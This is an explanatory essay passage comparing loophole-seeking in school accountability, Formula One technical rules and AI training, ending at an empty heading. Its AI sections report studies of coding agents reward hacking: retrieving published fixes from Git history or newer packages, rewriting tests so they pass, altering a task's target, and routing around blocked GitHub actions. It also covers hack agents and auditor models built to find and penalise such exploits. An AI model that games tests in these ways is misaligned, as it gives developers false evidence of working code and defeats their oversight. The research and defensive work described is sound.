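Progress 8 counts the pupils on a school's roll in January of the exam year, so a school can raise its average without improving anyone's grades if its weakest pupils leave before then. Ofsted, the school inspectorate, found in 2018 that about 19,000 pupils had left their school's roll between the last two years before their exams. About half did not reappear at another state school. Many families had good reasons to move, so the figure does not show how many pupils schools pushed out. But the incentive was strong, since one pupil who missed most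 exams could noticeably lower a small school's average. From 2018 the government limited how far a single very low score could lower the average, which weakened the incentive to remove low-scoring pupils. In 2019 Ofsted began to penalize schools it caught removing pupils for the school's benefit.

Some evidence suggests that publishing school results helps pupils. Wales stopped publishing its school tables in 2001, while England continued. Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth (2013), in *A Natural Experiment in School Accountability*, found that Welsh pupils then fell behind similar English pupils by a total of nearly two GCSE grades per pupil across all subjects. The best schools were largely unaffected. But GCSEs were the measure that English schools had most reason to inflate, so this comparison is weaker evidence of learning than the NAEP results.

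The government now plans to revise Progress 8 too. Critics objected that its academic slots pushed pupils away from the arts. In February 2026, the Department for Education's *Key stage 4 performance measures and targeted RISE extension* proposed two slots for science, two for breadth and two for free choice, alongside English and maths. The two breadth subjects would have to come from different categories among humanities, creative subjects and languages. No more than two vocational awards could count. The changes would first apply to exams in 2029. Schools Week's *DfE ignores Francis review and proposes sweeping Progress 8 reform* reports that the plan departed from the recommendations of the government's own curriculum review.

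The same document proposes abolishing the EBacc, a separate measure of how many pupils take a set of academic subjects. The department's reason is that more pupils took those subjects at GCSE, but the number studying them after 16 did not rise. This resembles a finding of score inflation.

The new slots would change which subjects schools have reason to drop. At present history and geography can both count in the academic slots. Under the proposal, only one of them could fill a breadth slot, and a pupil who took art and French would need neither. Ministers had promised a decision by the summer, but Booth (2026), in *Delay to Progress 8 reforms could hinder GCSE choices*, reported in October that they had put it off. On 30 November the government included Progress 8 in a new consultation, the Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026), which runs until 7 February 2027. The same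 day, the department also promised new vocational GCSEs in *New curriculum will make school unmissable* (2026). Two days later the schools minister said the government would monitor the effects on breadth, amid fears that humanities could take a "significant hit" (Kenney, 2026, *DfE to 'carefully monitor' progress 8 reforms, minister says*).

This time the department is looking for side effects before it introduces the change. But it has to publish the rules well in advance so schools can plan courses and hire teachers, which gives schools years to work out which combinations of subjects score best.

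### Audit questions inside the test

NAEP can reveal score inflation across a state but not in a particular school. England's National Reference Test, which a sample of pupils has taken each year since 2017, has the same limitation. It reuses questions that the exam regulator keeps secret. The results help the regulator judge whether better GCSE results reflect better work.

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Anton Béguin, 2010) proposed putting the audit inside the high-stakes test. Some questions would cover the same curriculum as the rest but avoid the formats and topics that schools have learned to expect. For instance, if a test always shows the slope of a straight line on a graph, an audit question might give a table of values instead. Pupils who understand slope should manage both, while those who have memorized a trick for reading the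 graph will struggle with the table.

In the earlier example, pupils knew 80% of the material in the favoured topics and 50% in the rest. They would score 80% on ordinary questions and 50% on audit questions from the neglected topics. A gap alone is weak evidence of coaching, because the audit questions may be harder. Researchers need to know the size of the gap for uncoached pupils, and then look for schools where it is larger.

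*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz et al., 2016) reports three pilot studies with New York State's maths tests in 2011 and 2012. The researchers found signs of inflation, even though the design of the tests restricted the audit questions they could write. The pilots attached no consequences to the audit results, so they did not test how schools would respond to penalties for a large gap between scores on the regular questions and the audit questions. Such penalties would give schools a reason to coach for the audit questions too, and the test's designers would have to keep writing new ones that schools could not predict.

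## Formula One: technical rules and the engineers who read them

Formula One is a motor-racing championship in which teams design their own cars to a common set of technical rules. In 2026 it had 11 teams, 22 cars and five engine manufacturers. The governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), can inspect any of those cars and sometimes changes a rule within months of a complaint. Regulators of schools and road cars are rarely so well placed to repair their rules. But each team employs hundreds of engineers to make its car faster by any means the rules allow.

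### From a rule to a test

A technical rule usually sets a limit and a procedure for checking it. FIA staff draft both after consulting the teams, the engine manufacturers and Formula One Management (FOM), which runs the sport's commercial side. Committees that include the competitors vote on changes, and the FIA's World Motor Sport Council gives final approval. The FIA can also issue technical directives, which explain how it will interpret an existing rule.

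At each race, inspectors check some of the cars. The FIA's *Technical Delegate's Report* (2026) lists their checks before the Monaco Grand Prix in June. They tested how far the front floor bent on two cars, took fuel samples from three and engine oil samples from two, and checked tyre temperatures on seven.

Most limits restrict something that makes a car faster, such as engine power or downforce, the air pressure that pushes the car onto the track. A team that stays well below a limit gives up speed, so its engineers aim for the limit. They also study how inspectors check it. Inspectors usually measure a stationary car, but on the track its parts are hot and under heavy load. A part that changes shape with heat or load can let the car pass inspection and then exceed the limit during the race.

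### The 16:1 limit

An engine's compression ratio is the volume of a cylinder when the piston is at the bottom of its stroke, divided by the volume when the piston is at the top. A higher ratio gets more power from the same fuel. For 2026 the FIA cut the maximum from 18:1 to 16:1, to make the engines easier for new manufacturers to build and better suited to sustainable fuel, according to Autosport's *FIA's engine compromise*. An October 2025 revision to the rules specified that inspectors would measure the ratio at ambient temperature, PlanetF1's *Toto Wolff* reports.

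Over the following winter, rivals came to believe that the Mercedes engine met the compression ratio limit when cold and exceeded it when hot. In most engines the ratio falls slightly as the parts warm up. Sárközi's *Political power play in F1* describes the allegation that some parts of the Mercedes engine expanded and pushed the piston closer to the top of the cylinder. Each piston sweeps about 267 cubic centimetres, so an engine with a ratio of 16:1 has 17.8 cubic centimetres left above the piston at the top of its stroke, and one with a ratio of 18:1 has 15.7. Raising the piston by less than half a millimetre would be enough to increase the ratio from 16:1 to 18:1, though Autosport thought Mercedes had gained much less than that. Mercedes has not published the design, and F1VILÁG's *Véget érhet a Mercedes kettős égésterének története* (2026), a Hungarian article that relays Italian press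 reports, describes a double combustion chamber instead.

Estimates of the benefit varied widely. Noble's *F1 moves to ban engine tricks and brings new test forward* reports that rivals put it at up to 13 horsepower, worth 0.3 to 0.4 seconds a lap. Toto Wolff, who runs the Mercedes team, said it was two or three horsepower, and the Red Bull driver Max Verstappen suggested 20 to 30. All of them had an interest in the answer. Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's director for single-seater racing, thought the gain was far smaller than the larger claims.

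Mercedes maintained that its engine was legal because Article C5.4.3 said that inspectors would measure the ratio at ambient temperature with the engine stationary. Its rivals cited Article 1.5, which requires cars to comply with all the rules "at all times during a competition". Autosport's *Is F1 engine vote a fair solution after Mercedes kept FIA* concluded that Mercedes had followed the wording but apparently not the spirit of the rules. European judges have disagreed over much the same question in cases about diesel cars, where they had to decide whether a limit applies only under test conditions.

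Wolff also said that Mercedes had kept the FIA informed while developing the engine and had received assurances that it was legal. Tombazis said nobody was alleging cheating, but he accepted that the wording did not fully achieve its objective. If Wolff is right, the FIA knew about the design before rivals complained, and it began repairing the rule more because of the rivals' pressure than because it had detected the problem.

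### The vote on the repair

The dispute reached the German press in early January. Autosport's *How the Mercedes engine discussion shows F1's new political reality* suggests this may have been a deliberate leak to put pressure on the FIA. Audi, Ferrari and Honda sent the FIA a joint letter. After technical experts met on 22 January, the FIA at first saw no need for a change. Red Bull, which also makes engines, then joined the complaint, leaving Mercedes alone against the other four manufacturers.

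In February the FIA announced a vote on a second test. It had worked with the manufacturers on a way to measure how the ratio changes as an engine warms up. From 1 August, each engine would have to meet the limit both at ambient temperature and at 130°C. The five manufacturers, the FIA and FOM each had a vote, and the change needed six of the seven. Mercedes could not block it alone, but two manufacturers together could, so Red Bull's position was decisive. PlanetF1 notes that people in the sport had linked Red Bull to the same technique before it joined the complaint.

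On 28 February the FIA announced a compromise that the manufacturers had approved unanimously. The hot test would start on 1 June instead of 1 August, and from 2027 inspectors would use only the hot test. The earlier date suited the rivals, while Mercedes got to keep the cold test for the rest of the season. Wolff had said beforehand that either outcome would make little difference to his team.

Mercedes wanted the cold test because a hot test alone would help engines that lose compression as they warm up. Suppose a rival's ratio falls by 0.4 as its engine warms up. The engine must start at 16.0 or lower to pass the cold test, so it races at 15.6 at most. With only a hot test, its designers can build it to 16.4 when cold and race at 16.0. This use of the 2027 rule is much less of an exploit than the one rivals alleged, because the engine still meets the limit at the test's operating temperature.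 But it does show that every manufacturer judged the repair by its effect on its own engine.

The new test is also a proxy for race conditions. PlanetF1's *Bernie Collins questions FIA compression ratio test as engine temperature gap emerges* cites Collins's point that engines reach about 350 to 400°C, so a part could in principle pass at 130°C and expand further on the track. The FIA added a broader rule that covers this case by prohibiting any component or arrangement designed or functioning to raise the ratio above 16:1 in operating conditions. The wording covers methods nobody has thought of yet, but inspectors still have to establish what happens inside a running engine.

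In November, F1VILÁG relayed reports that the FIA and the manufacturers had agreed to put a sensor in the combustion chamber from 2027 to measure the compression ratio in real time. The same reports claimed that inspectors had been letting hot engines cool before measuring them, to avoid burns, and that an approved tolerance allowed readings of up to 16.7:1. The FIA had not confirmed any of this. If the reports are correct, the hot test introduced in June was much weaker than it sounded, and the sensor would be the first check of the ratio under racing conditions.

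### Results before and after the hot test

The Associated Press' *There's been a change to F1's engine rules* (2026) counted seven races before the new test, but the war in Iran removed two of them from the spring calendar. Mercedes won the other five, as RacingNews365 noted on 1 June. Mercedes then won eight of the next 17, up to the Qatar Grand Prix on 29 November. Its driver Kimi Antonelli still secured the championship with four races to spare.

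Other results count against the idea that the drop occurred because the hot test removed an illicit advantage. Mercedes drivers started from pole position, the reward for the fastest time in qualifying, at all five races before the change and at the first five after it. McLaren, which uses the same make of engine, would presumably have lost power too, but it won none of the first five races and three of the next 17.

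The FIA had tested the Mercedes engine hot and cold before the season, and it passed both tests, according to a BBC report relayed by F1 Oversteer. This would explain why Mercedes voted for the change. The results are consistent with an engine that never exceeded the limit by much, but also with one that exceeded it only in conditions the hot test didn't reproduce.

TheJudge13's *Mercedes cheating claims resurface after Antonelli's championship triumph* (2026) points out that upgrades, circuits, reliability and weather also affect results, and that there is no official finding that Mercedes broke the rules. Two other changes came within weeks of the hot test. Mercedes had to alter its diffuser, the part of the floor that speeds up the air leaving the underside of the car, after rivals questioned the design (*Mercedes forced to alter controversial diffuser after rival F1 team scrutiny*, 2026).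 The FIA also gave Mercedes extra opportunities to upgrade its engine (Valantine, *'No favours'*, 2026).

Those upgrades came from a scheme to help manufacturers with weaker engines catch up. An FIA review had apparently rated Red Bull's combustion engine above Mercedes'. In *Red Bull explains FIA engine review* (2026), Red Bull's team principal, Laurent Mekies, said that not a single data sample supported this. Nobody has shown that any manufacturer hid its power, but the scheme gives them all a reason to look weak. Car makers had a similar incentive when a high starting value for CO2 would mean easier targets later.

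### Diffusers, wings and fuel flow

For the 2009 season, the FIA sharply reduced the downforce cars could produce. According to RaceFans, Brawn, Toyota and Williams found that a quirk in the rules allowed a much larger diffuser than the rule-makers expected. Rivals protested, but the FIA's court of appeal ruled in April that the design was legal. Other teams copied it, Brawn won both championships, and a ban took effect only in 2011. Pat Symonds, an engineer who later helped to write F1's rules, told Motor Sport in *F1's new 2022 aero rules* that most teams had overcome the 2009 restrictions before the season began, which he blamed on the limited research behind the restrictions.

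The dispute over flexible wings has lasted much longer. A wing that bends backwards at high speed creates less drag on the straights and can return to its normal shape for the corners. The rules require bodywork to be rigid, but every material bends a little, so inspectors apply a fixed load and measure the movement. Engineers can design a wing that barely moves under that load but bends much more under the larger or differently distributed forces of a race. The FIA introduced stiffer rear-wing tests during the 2021 season. That autumn, after Red Bull accused Mercedes, inspectors found no illegal wing on any car, though Tombazis conceded that the tests could miss some kinds of bending. In 2025 the FIA cut the permitted movement of a front wing under a 100 kg load from 15 mm to 10 mm.

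Each tighter test leaves parts less room to bend, so the exploit can shrink even though it never disappears. The Race's *F1's new philosophy in combatting design loopholes* quotes one person who expected that teams would always let parts flex as far as the tests allow, because "you can't uninvent that".

In 2019, Formula One engines could burn no more than 100 kg of fuel an hour, and a sensor sampled the flow many times a second. Rivals suspected that Ferrari had found a way to exceed the limit between samples, which Ferrari denied. Red Bull asked the FIA whether such a system would be legal, and the FIA ruled in a technical directive that it would not. For 2020, the FIA required a second sensor that teams could not monitor, which made it much harder to time the flow around the measurements.

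In February 2020 the FIA announced a confidential settlement with Ferrari, saying it was not fully satisfied that the engine had always operated legally but could not prove a breach. Ferrari fell from second in the 2019 team championship to sixth in 2020. The fall is suggestive but, as with Mercedes, does not show what the engine had been doing. The second sensor could prevent future exploits of this kind without settling whether Ferrari had used one.

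### Protecting the budget cap

The FIA also caps each team's annual spending, at $215 million in 2026. Several teams have sister divisions that work on other technology, such as yachts and bicycles, and their staff don't count towards the cap. Rivals have long suspected that some of these staff also help with the racing car. Noble (2026) notes in *FIA imposes draconian rules on teams to stop cost cap exploitation* that nobody has proved it.

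The FIA has patched this weakness repeatedly. In 2023 it required teams to account for any intellectual property that a sister division passed to the racing side. It later made them count the full salary of anyone who contributed to the racing team toward the cap, instead of only part of it when that person split their time between the two. But a sister-division designer working nearby could still give the racing team advice that didn't appear in the accounts.

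In October 2026 the FIA approved 12 pages of new rules for 2027 that physically separate racing staff from staff on other projects. Teams must divide their factories with electronic doors and keep the access logs for three years. The two groups can use the same wind tunnel only at different times. They can eat in the same canteen, but nobody can do their main work there. Their computer systems must be separate, and information can never flow from the other projects to the racing team. Anyone who moves to the racing side must first spend three months without working on either side.

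This repair is broader than the earlier ones because it doesn't depend on identifying which conversations helped the car. Enforcement depends on where people were rather than what they know, and door records can help to establish that. It also places a heavier burden on honest teams, which lose useful contact between engineers and may have to rearrange their buildings to prevent something that perhaps only a few teams were doing. Several teams resisted, but the FIA pushed the rules through.

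### Rivals as inspectors

Tombazis told Autosport that perhaps 15 or 20 people at the FIA deal with regulations, while each team has 200 or 300 focused on performance. Across 11 teams, that is more than 100 performance engineers for every person who works on the rules, not counting engine manufacturers. He called it "inevitable" that loopholes would arise.

The comparison exaggerates the FIA's disadvantage, because the engineers also study each other's cars closely. They know what is physically plausible, and their teams lose points if a rival's exploit goes unpunished. The compression-ratio dispute became public two months before the first race, whereas Volkswagen sold cars with test-detecting software for years. Audi and Ferrari could estimate what a higher compression ratio would be worth, but Volkswagen's customers had no way to measure the exhaust.

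Rivals are less useful for policing an exploit that helps every team. In 2022, new rules aimed to reduce the turbulent air behind each car so that others could follow closely and overtake. Mercedes designed a front wing with gaps that pushed turbulent air outwards, which helped its own car but undermined this aim. The Race's *How F1 teams broke the ground effect era* reports that the FIA closed the loophole, but Mercedes and others found another way to get the same effect. A team that saw the idea on a competitor's car could gain more by copying it than by complaining, and the main losers were spectators, who had no engineers to inspect the cars.

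Competitors also help to decide which exploits the FIA repairs. Until 2021, changing a rule during the season required unanimous agreement from the teams, so a team with a loophole could vote to keep it open (Coch, 2020, *F1 moving to close off technical loopholes from 2021*). *F1 set for rule change to shut down 2021 loopholes* adds that the repair would then have to wait until after the season. The Race's *How F1 hopes to stop 'corruption and destruction' of 2021 rules* describes the replacement system, which has 30 votes, ten each for the FIA, F1 and the teams. A change for the following year would need 25 votes and a change during the season 28, so it would take three teams, rather than one, to block a repair during the season. The three teams with double diffusers in 2009 could therefore still have protected them for the whole season under the new system.

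### Looking for loopholes before the first race

F1's managers also tried to find exploits before the teams did. Ross Brawn, whose team had won with the double diffuser, became F1's managing director of motorsport. He assembled a group, including Symonds, who had worked for Benetton, Marussia and Williams, to research the rules that took effect in 2022. According to the FIA, the group and its FIA colleagues began trying to break their own rules in 2019. An official told Autosport that F1's aerodynamicists stopped thinking as rule-makers and worked as a team's designers would, to see how far they could stretch the wording. If they found a faster wing that spoiled the air for the car behind, the rule-makers could change the text before anyone built it.

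The group had only about five people in F1's aerodynamics department. A consultancy at the Sauber team helped them and kept the work separate from Sauber's own racing engineers, according to Motorsport Week. F1 also offered some teams incentives to take part. But a team that finds a valuable loophole has a strong reason to keep it secret until the racing starts, so the offer probably worked best for ideas that a team expected others to find.

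Brawn later called this work a "rule-busting phase", according to GPFans' *F1 reveal "rule-busting phase" to combat loopholes with 2022 cars*. He did not claim that it had found every loophole, and the Mercedes front wing soon showed that it had not. Tombazis later admitted that the rules had been too permissive in some areas because the rule-makers had not foreseen how serious the problem would become. Nobody knows how many other exploits the exercise prevented, since those never appeared on a car. The group could search without a race deadline, and Brawn planned to keep it working after the rules came out. But it could not try as many designs as ten teams would once there were points to win.

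The FIA and F1 gain knowledge from former team engineers that would be hard to learn from outside, but these engineers can also take knowledge of the rules back to a competitor. Symonds left F1 in 2024 to advise the project that became the Cadillac team.

The FIA does not want to prevent every clever reading of its rules. Tombazis said he didn't want to "stifle innovation", and part of the sport's appeal is that an engineer may see something everyone else has missed. An education ministry has no comparable reason to welcome a school's clever ways of improving its position in exam tables. Tombazis distinguished a new combustion system, which he would presumably welcome, from a way to exceed a limit stated in the rules. The double diffuser shows how hard it can be to make that distinction. It defeated the purpose of the 2009 rules, but it also took a team that had almost closed that winter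 to both championships, and many fans remember it with admiration.

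## Closing loopholes in AI training environments

AI developers can use an AI system to do the job of F1's loophole-hunting group and repeat the search as often as their budget allows. Some now do this for coding tasks, where reinforcement learning rewards an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) when its code passes a set of tests.

### How an agent passes without solving the task

A typical coding environment contains a real software project as it stood just before its programmers fixed a bug. The agent receives a description of the bug and can read files, edit them and run commands. When it finishes, a program runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second already passes on the old code and should keep passing, which guards against repairs that break something else. In the simplest scheme, the agent earns a reward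 of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The tests are a proxy for a working fix, and they can be too weak. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from a set that developers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the code passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation the bug description covered.

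Even with perfect tests, an agent can pass by finding the published fix and copying it, an exploit known as solution leakage. The bugs are old, so later versions of the project usually contain the fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese electronics and car maker Xiaomi, describes an agent that had to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, and installed a newer version to read its source code. Another agent downloaded the latest code of the plotting library Matplotlib. Agents can also find the fix offline. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that retrieved it from the project's Git history, the record of every past change, or copied a finished version that the build process had left in another folder.

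Checking whether a newer version has fixed the bug would be sensible for a programmer at work, but it is an exploit here because the training should teach the model to repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Looking up fixes also distorts tests of finished models. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding company Cursor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions on one benchmark.

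### Hunting for exploits before training

When Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026, it was the top model with downloadable weights on one widely used index, according to *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026). In early experiments, Xiaomi's researchers had noticed that their models tended to hack rewards. They rewrote some of these cases so that the model recognizes its faulty reasoning and returns to the task, and added the corrected versions to an earlier stage of training.

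They also cleaned the environments by deleting build logs, leftover copies of the fix and compiled files that might reveal it, and by cutting the Git history at the point where the task begins. They blocked access to the outside network but kept the other software that each project needs to run. They instructed the agent not to look for existing solutions.

Then a "hack agent" attacked the cleaned environments. The researchers gave it examples of known exploits and also had it look for new ones. It found many that they had never seen in training and that their cleaning had missed. They closed these and ran the agent again, and it found more. The share of environments it could exploit fell over repeated rounds, and Xiaomi stopped when the agent could no longer find an exploit in any environment.

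"None found" depends on how hard and how well the agent searched, so the apparent convergence in this record may not be real. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), an attacking agent can read the code that scores the task, and a second agent repairs each weakness the attacker finds. The loop may end once the attacker fails within a fixed budget of attempts, so a larger budget might have turned up another exploit.

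Extra attempts help only with exploits that the attacker can think of. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two fairly small models practised on known exploits and then looked for 13 new types. Each found about 35% of the new exploits. If every exploit had a 35% chance of discovery on each independent attempt, ten attempts would miss only about 1% of them. But if the model can never recognize the other 65%, more attempts won't find them. Xiaomi's hack agent may be much better than these models, but its final score of zero could occur in either case.

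### Zero reward for confirmed cases

Xiaomi expected the model to discover more exploits as it improved, so researchers audited its recorded attempts throughout training and used what they found to clean the environments further. For most coding tasks, an AI grader also compared attempts during training. It could read the code and run its own tests, and it set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked or outside answer.

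A reward of zero has a strong effect because training compares each attempt with others at the same task. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts pass, and 2 of the 8 copied the fix. The average reward is 0.5, so all eight passing attempts get an advantage of 0.5, and training makes each of them more likely. If the grader catches the two copies and gives them zero, the average falls to 0.375. The copies then have an advantage of −0.375, the same as the failures, while the advantage of the six honest solutions rises to 0.625.

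The confirmed share of hacks stayed below 2% throughout the final training runs of both the Pro model and the smaller Flash model. But this share counts only the hacks the grader caught. A confirmed share of 2% would mean a true share of 2.5% if the grader catches four hacks in five, and 20% if it catches one in ten. The grader looked for evidence of a copied answer, so it would not count code that passed only because the tests were weak, or a fix that the model had memorized before the task began. Memorization is a problem in evaluation too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites leaked training data as one reason for abandoning a popular coding benchmark.

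The runs also lasted only 30 steps, where a step is one update of the model. Each step used about 25,000 attempts, so the model had roughly 750,000 chances to stumble on an exploit but only 30 opportunities to change in response. Its scores on coding benchmarks were still rising during the run, so a longer run could produce a more capable optimizer than the one these environments withstood.

### Code written to get past the tests

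Models that Xiaomi trained without the online grader provide evidence on nearby exploits. Separate audits judged their code as a project's maintainers might. Under pressure to pass more tests, these models increasingly added code for situations that might never arise, loosened input checks, changed settings just for the evaluation, and wrote code that caught and ignored errors. Such changes raise the chance of passing but make the software harder to maintain. Models trained with the grader tended to make smaller, more precise changes.

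Whether the defensive clutter counts as a nearest unblocked strategy depends on whether it replaced copying. It partly fits the idea, because the bans covered copied answers and clutter was another way to raise the score that no ban covered. However, Xiaomi compared training with and without the grader, rather than cleaned and uncleaned environments, so the clutter might have appeared even if every leak had stayed open. Clutter also differs from copying in that the agent may still have solved much of the task.

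*The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), an overview by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives a clearer example. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands that served the same aim.

Xiaomi's grader reduced the clutter because it judged the quality of solutions as well as whether they passed. It ranked the successful solutions by criteria such as whether they changed more than necessary or had effects outside the task. It then moved reward from the worse ones to the better ones, so a cluttered solution received less reward even when it passed every test. In the earlier example, six honest solutions each had an advantage of 0.625. If the grader halves the weight of three of them and training preserves the total, those three fall to about 0.42 and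 the other three rise to about 0.83.

But the model now trains against the grader too, and Wang and colleagues warn that models and their evaluators can come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other. The separate audits are less exposed to this problem because they were not part of the reward.

### Penalties and cleaner training data

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment where a program can count exactly how often a model cheats, which nobody can do in most coding tasks. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57. It can edit both the file that contains the problem and the file that tests the answer. One model that failed to reach 57 changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Other models rewrote the test so that it always passed. The training reward depended on the test, while the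 researchers checked the arithmetic separately.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then gave the others about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. They had kept every example that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these involved cheating. Several of the models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96% of its final answers. Llama-3.1-8B received the same examples but still almost never cheated.

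Khalifa and colleagues tried several repairs on Qwen2.5-7B. All of them brought cheating below 20%, but their effects on honest work varied much more. A strict instruction not to tamper with the test reduced the share of correct answers to zero. Penalties for detected cheating let the model keep improving at the real task. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best, with almost no cheating and about 78% of answers correct. They therefore recommend filtering the data where developers can verify it once in advance, and using penalties otherwise.

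Penalties also helped on ordinary programming problems that the model had not trained on. As the penalty rose, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on the HumanEval problems and from 14% to 3% on a harder set from LeetCode. The penalty was for tampering with files, but the cheating on the new problems mostly consisted of writing in the answers to the visible tests, so discouraging one exploit made a different one less common. This is evidence against a strict version of the nearest-unblocked argument. The repair was still incomplete, because the original model had cheated in only about 3% of passing HumanEval solutions.

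The size of the penalty also matters because a detected cheat in these experiments still earned at least a quarter of the full reward, while a failure earned nothing. On a problem the model cannot solve, it therefore earns more by cheating than by failing honestly. Xiaomi's rule of zero reward removes that incentive if the grader catches the cheat. Detection was easy in Countdown-Code because every cheat changed a file, but cheating spread over many steps of a real project leaves less obvious traces.

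### Training the detector against the exploit-finder

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, automate both the search for exploits and their detection. The Hacker model learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without being detected. The Auditor model learns to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity, which contains information that the final score leaves out. Once both have an initial strategy, the Auditor updates only when the Hacker is evading detection. It also trains on stored exploits that it previously failed to detect, so that it doesn't forget them.

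In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and use it while training a new model. They multiply each score by a power of the Auditor's confidence that the answer is genuine. On coding tasks, genuine answers kept on average about 80% of their reward, and exploits kept about 7%.

Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests in 56.9% of its coding answers after ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with 18.4% under the Auditor. It also solved slightly more held-out problems under the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues then tested a more conventional patch, retraining the reward model once on the exploits the Hacker had found. This left gaming at 32.3%, so a list of known exploits doesn't account for all of the Auditor's benefit.

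Gaming was still far above the 3.8% before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues argue that a frozen Auditor is robust because it has already faced a model that was trying to evade it. Yet the new model gets more reward whenever the Auditor mistakes an exploit for a genuine answer, so training still favours exploits the Auditor misses. The Auditor's skill also transferred poorly between code and other settings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an Auditor trained and tested on code scored 0.84. Auditors trained on code and tested on flattery or overlong answers, or the reverse, scored between 0.55 and 0.62. Catching a new kind of exploit may therefore require a new round of hunting.

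### Why repair is easier here

An AI developer controls the tests, the environment and the optimizer. Xiaomi could block network access or change a reward without negotiation, whereas Mercedes helped negotiate the rule under which its engine would be tested, and car makers lobbied against the correction for plug-in hybrids. The developer can still have a motive to overlook exploits, since high scores help sell a model. Xiaomi has opened some of its work to outside scrutiny by publishing a set of environments and streaming the training runs publicly, as TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) reports.

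Logs also make detection easier because they record the agent's commands. Auditors who discover a new trick can search the logs of old attempts for it, whereas the FIA had no comparable record for Ferrari's engine.

Retesting is also cheap. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, the extra checks on two training sets cost about $46 and $27 in model fees. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the Pro model, and even its much heavier online grading accounted for only 12.7% of that, or about $330,000. School reforms, by contrast, take years to test on real pupils.

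Finally, developers can close a loophole before anyone relies on the model. An exploit at this stage wastes computing power and may teach the model a bad habit, but developers can return to an earlier version and train again. Closing the loophole is not enough, because the cheating examples in Countdown-Code influenced models long after the researchers stopped showing them. Much of this work also depends on having a known answer to compare with, such as the published fix for an old software bug, and many of the jobs people will give to a released model have no such answer.

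## Simulated regulations that are patched after every exploit

Few tasks outside software come with an answer key, but for old regulations, the amendments that later closed their loopholes come close to being one. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed such amendments from real rules and trained a language model to score well under what remained. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated environments. Thirty-two are historical and range from insider-trading law to airline ticket terms. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted with the help of an AI model, and the last 20 move those planted loopholes into invented worlds, where a hospital might become a "restoration sanctum".

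### One round of the loop

The model in training, Qwen3-30B, reads a regulation, its assigned role, the scoring rules and any patches so far, then writes six plans in ordinary prose. In the airline environment, it plays a traveller who earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the outcomes. It matches each plan to a fixed list of possible actions, works out their consequences from a written description of the environment, and adds up the points. Qwen never sees the list or the description.

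A plan that violates a patch receives no reward. A valid plan receives 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus a bonus of up to 1 for its rank among the valid plans. If two of the six plans violate a patch and the best of the other four sets a record, those four receive about 2, 1.17, 0.83 and 0.5, including rank bonuses of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The average over all six is 0.75, so training makes the record-setting plan much more likely and the two that violate a patch less likely.

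Gemini then writes a patch for each successful exploit, and the next round's prompt includes these patches. The main experiment runs for ten rounds, or 60 plans, in each environment.

The prompt never mentions loopholes, but the reward strongly encourages finding them, since an exploit that worked in one round earns nothing in the next and the largest rewards go to plans that beat the record. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the models' high scores unsurprising for a similar reason. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 460* that the tasks are basically tests of capability with "some dash of grey morality". The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models start gaming rules on their own, but it is more useful as a test of how well patches hold up against a persistent search.

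### How much the training added

For 61% of the real historical amendments, at least one of the trained model's plans exploited the weakness that the amendment had closed. Of the model's distinct plans, 91% matched an amendment.

Liu and colleagues gave the same budget of 60 plans to methods that leave the model unchanged. Writing all the plans at once without feedback matched 54% of the amendments. An evolutionary search, which combined and altered the highest-scoring plans, matched 53%. Prompting the model round by round with the growing list of patches matched only 43%, because the model tended to produce narrow variations on the same trick. Patches alone seem to have made the untrained model search less effectively, and training more than made up for this.

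The lead over simple sampling is modest, and part of it was present before training had much chance, if any, to work. The first plan recorded in each training run matched 44% of the amendments on average, compared with 34% for the first sampled plan. In a separate test on three environments, the researchers reset the model's training every three rounds, and the share of amendments it matched fell only from 70% to 67%.

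Training did not do best on the planted loopholes either. In the invented worlds, simple sampling matched 61% of the patches and the trained model matched 52%. In the environments with realistic institutions, evolutionary search and training each matched about 52%. Liu and colleagues suggest that once a method finds a planted loophole, it has little left to look for, whereas real rules have many weak points.

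Other results suggest that training matters more. In a social-media environment, the trained model's best score was 25 times the best score from repeated prompting. A model trained only on the historical rules also did better on the planted loopholes than models trained on those loopholes directly, by more than 15 percentage points at its best checkpoint. Picking the best checkpoint makes the result look stronger, but the result still suggests that some of the skill is general and would survive a patch to any one rule, much as Eurisko's design lessons carried over to its second tournament.

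### Penalties and other defences

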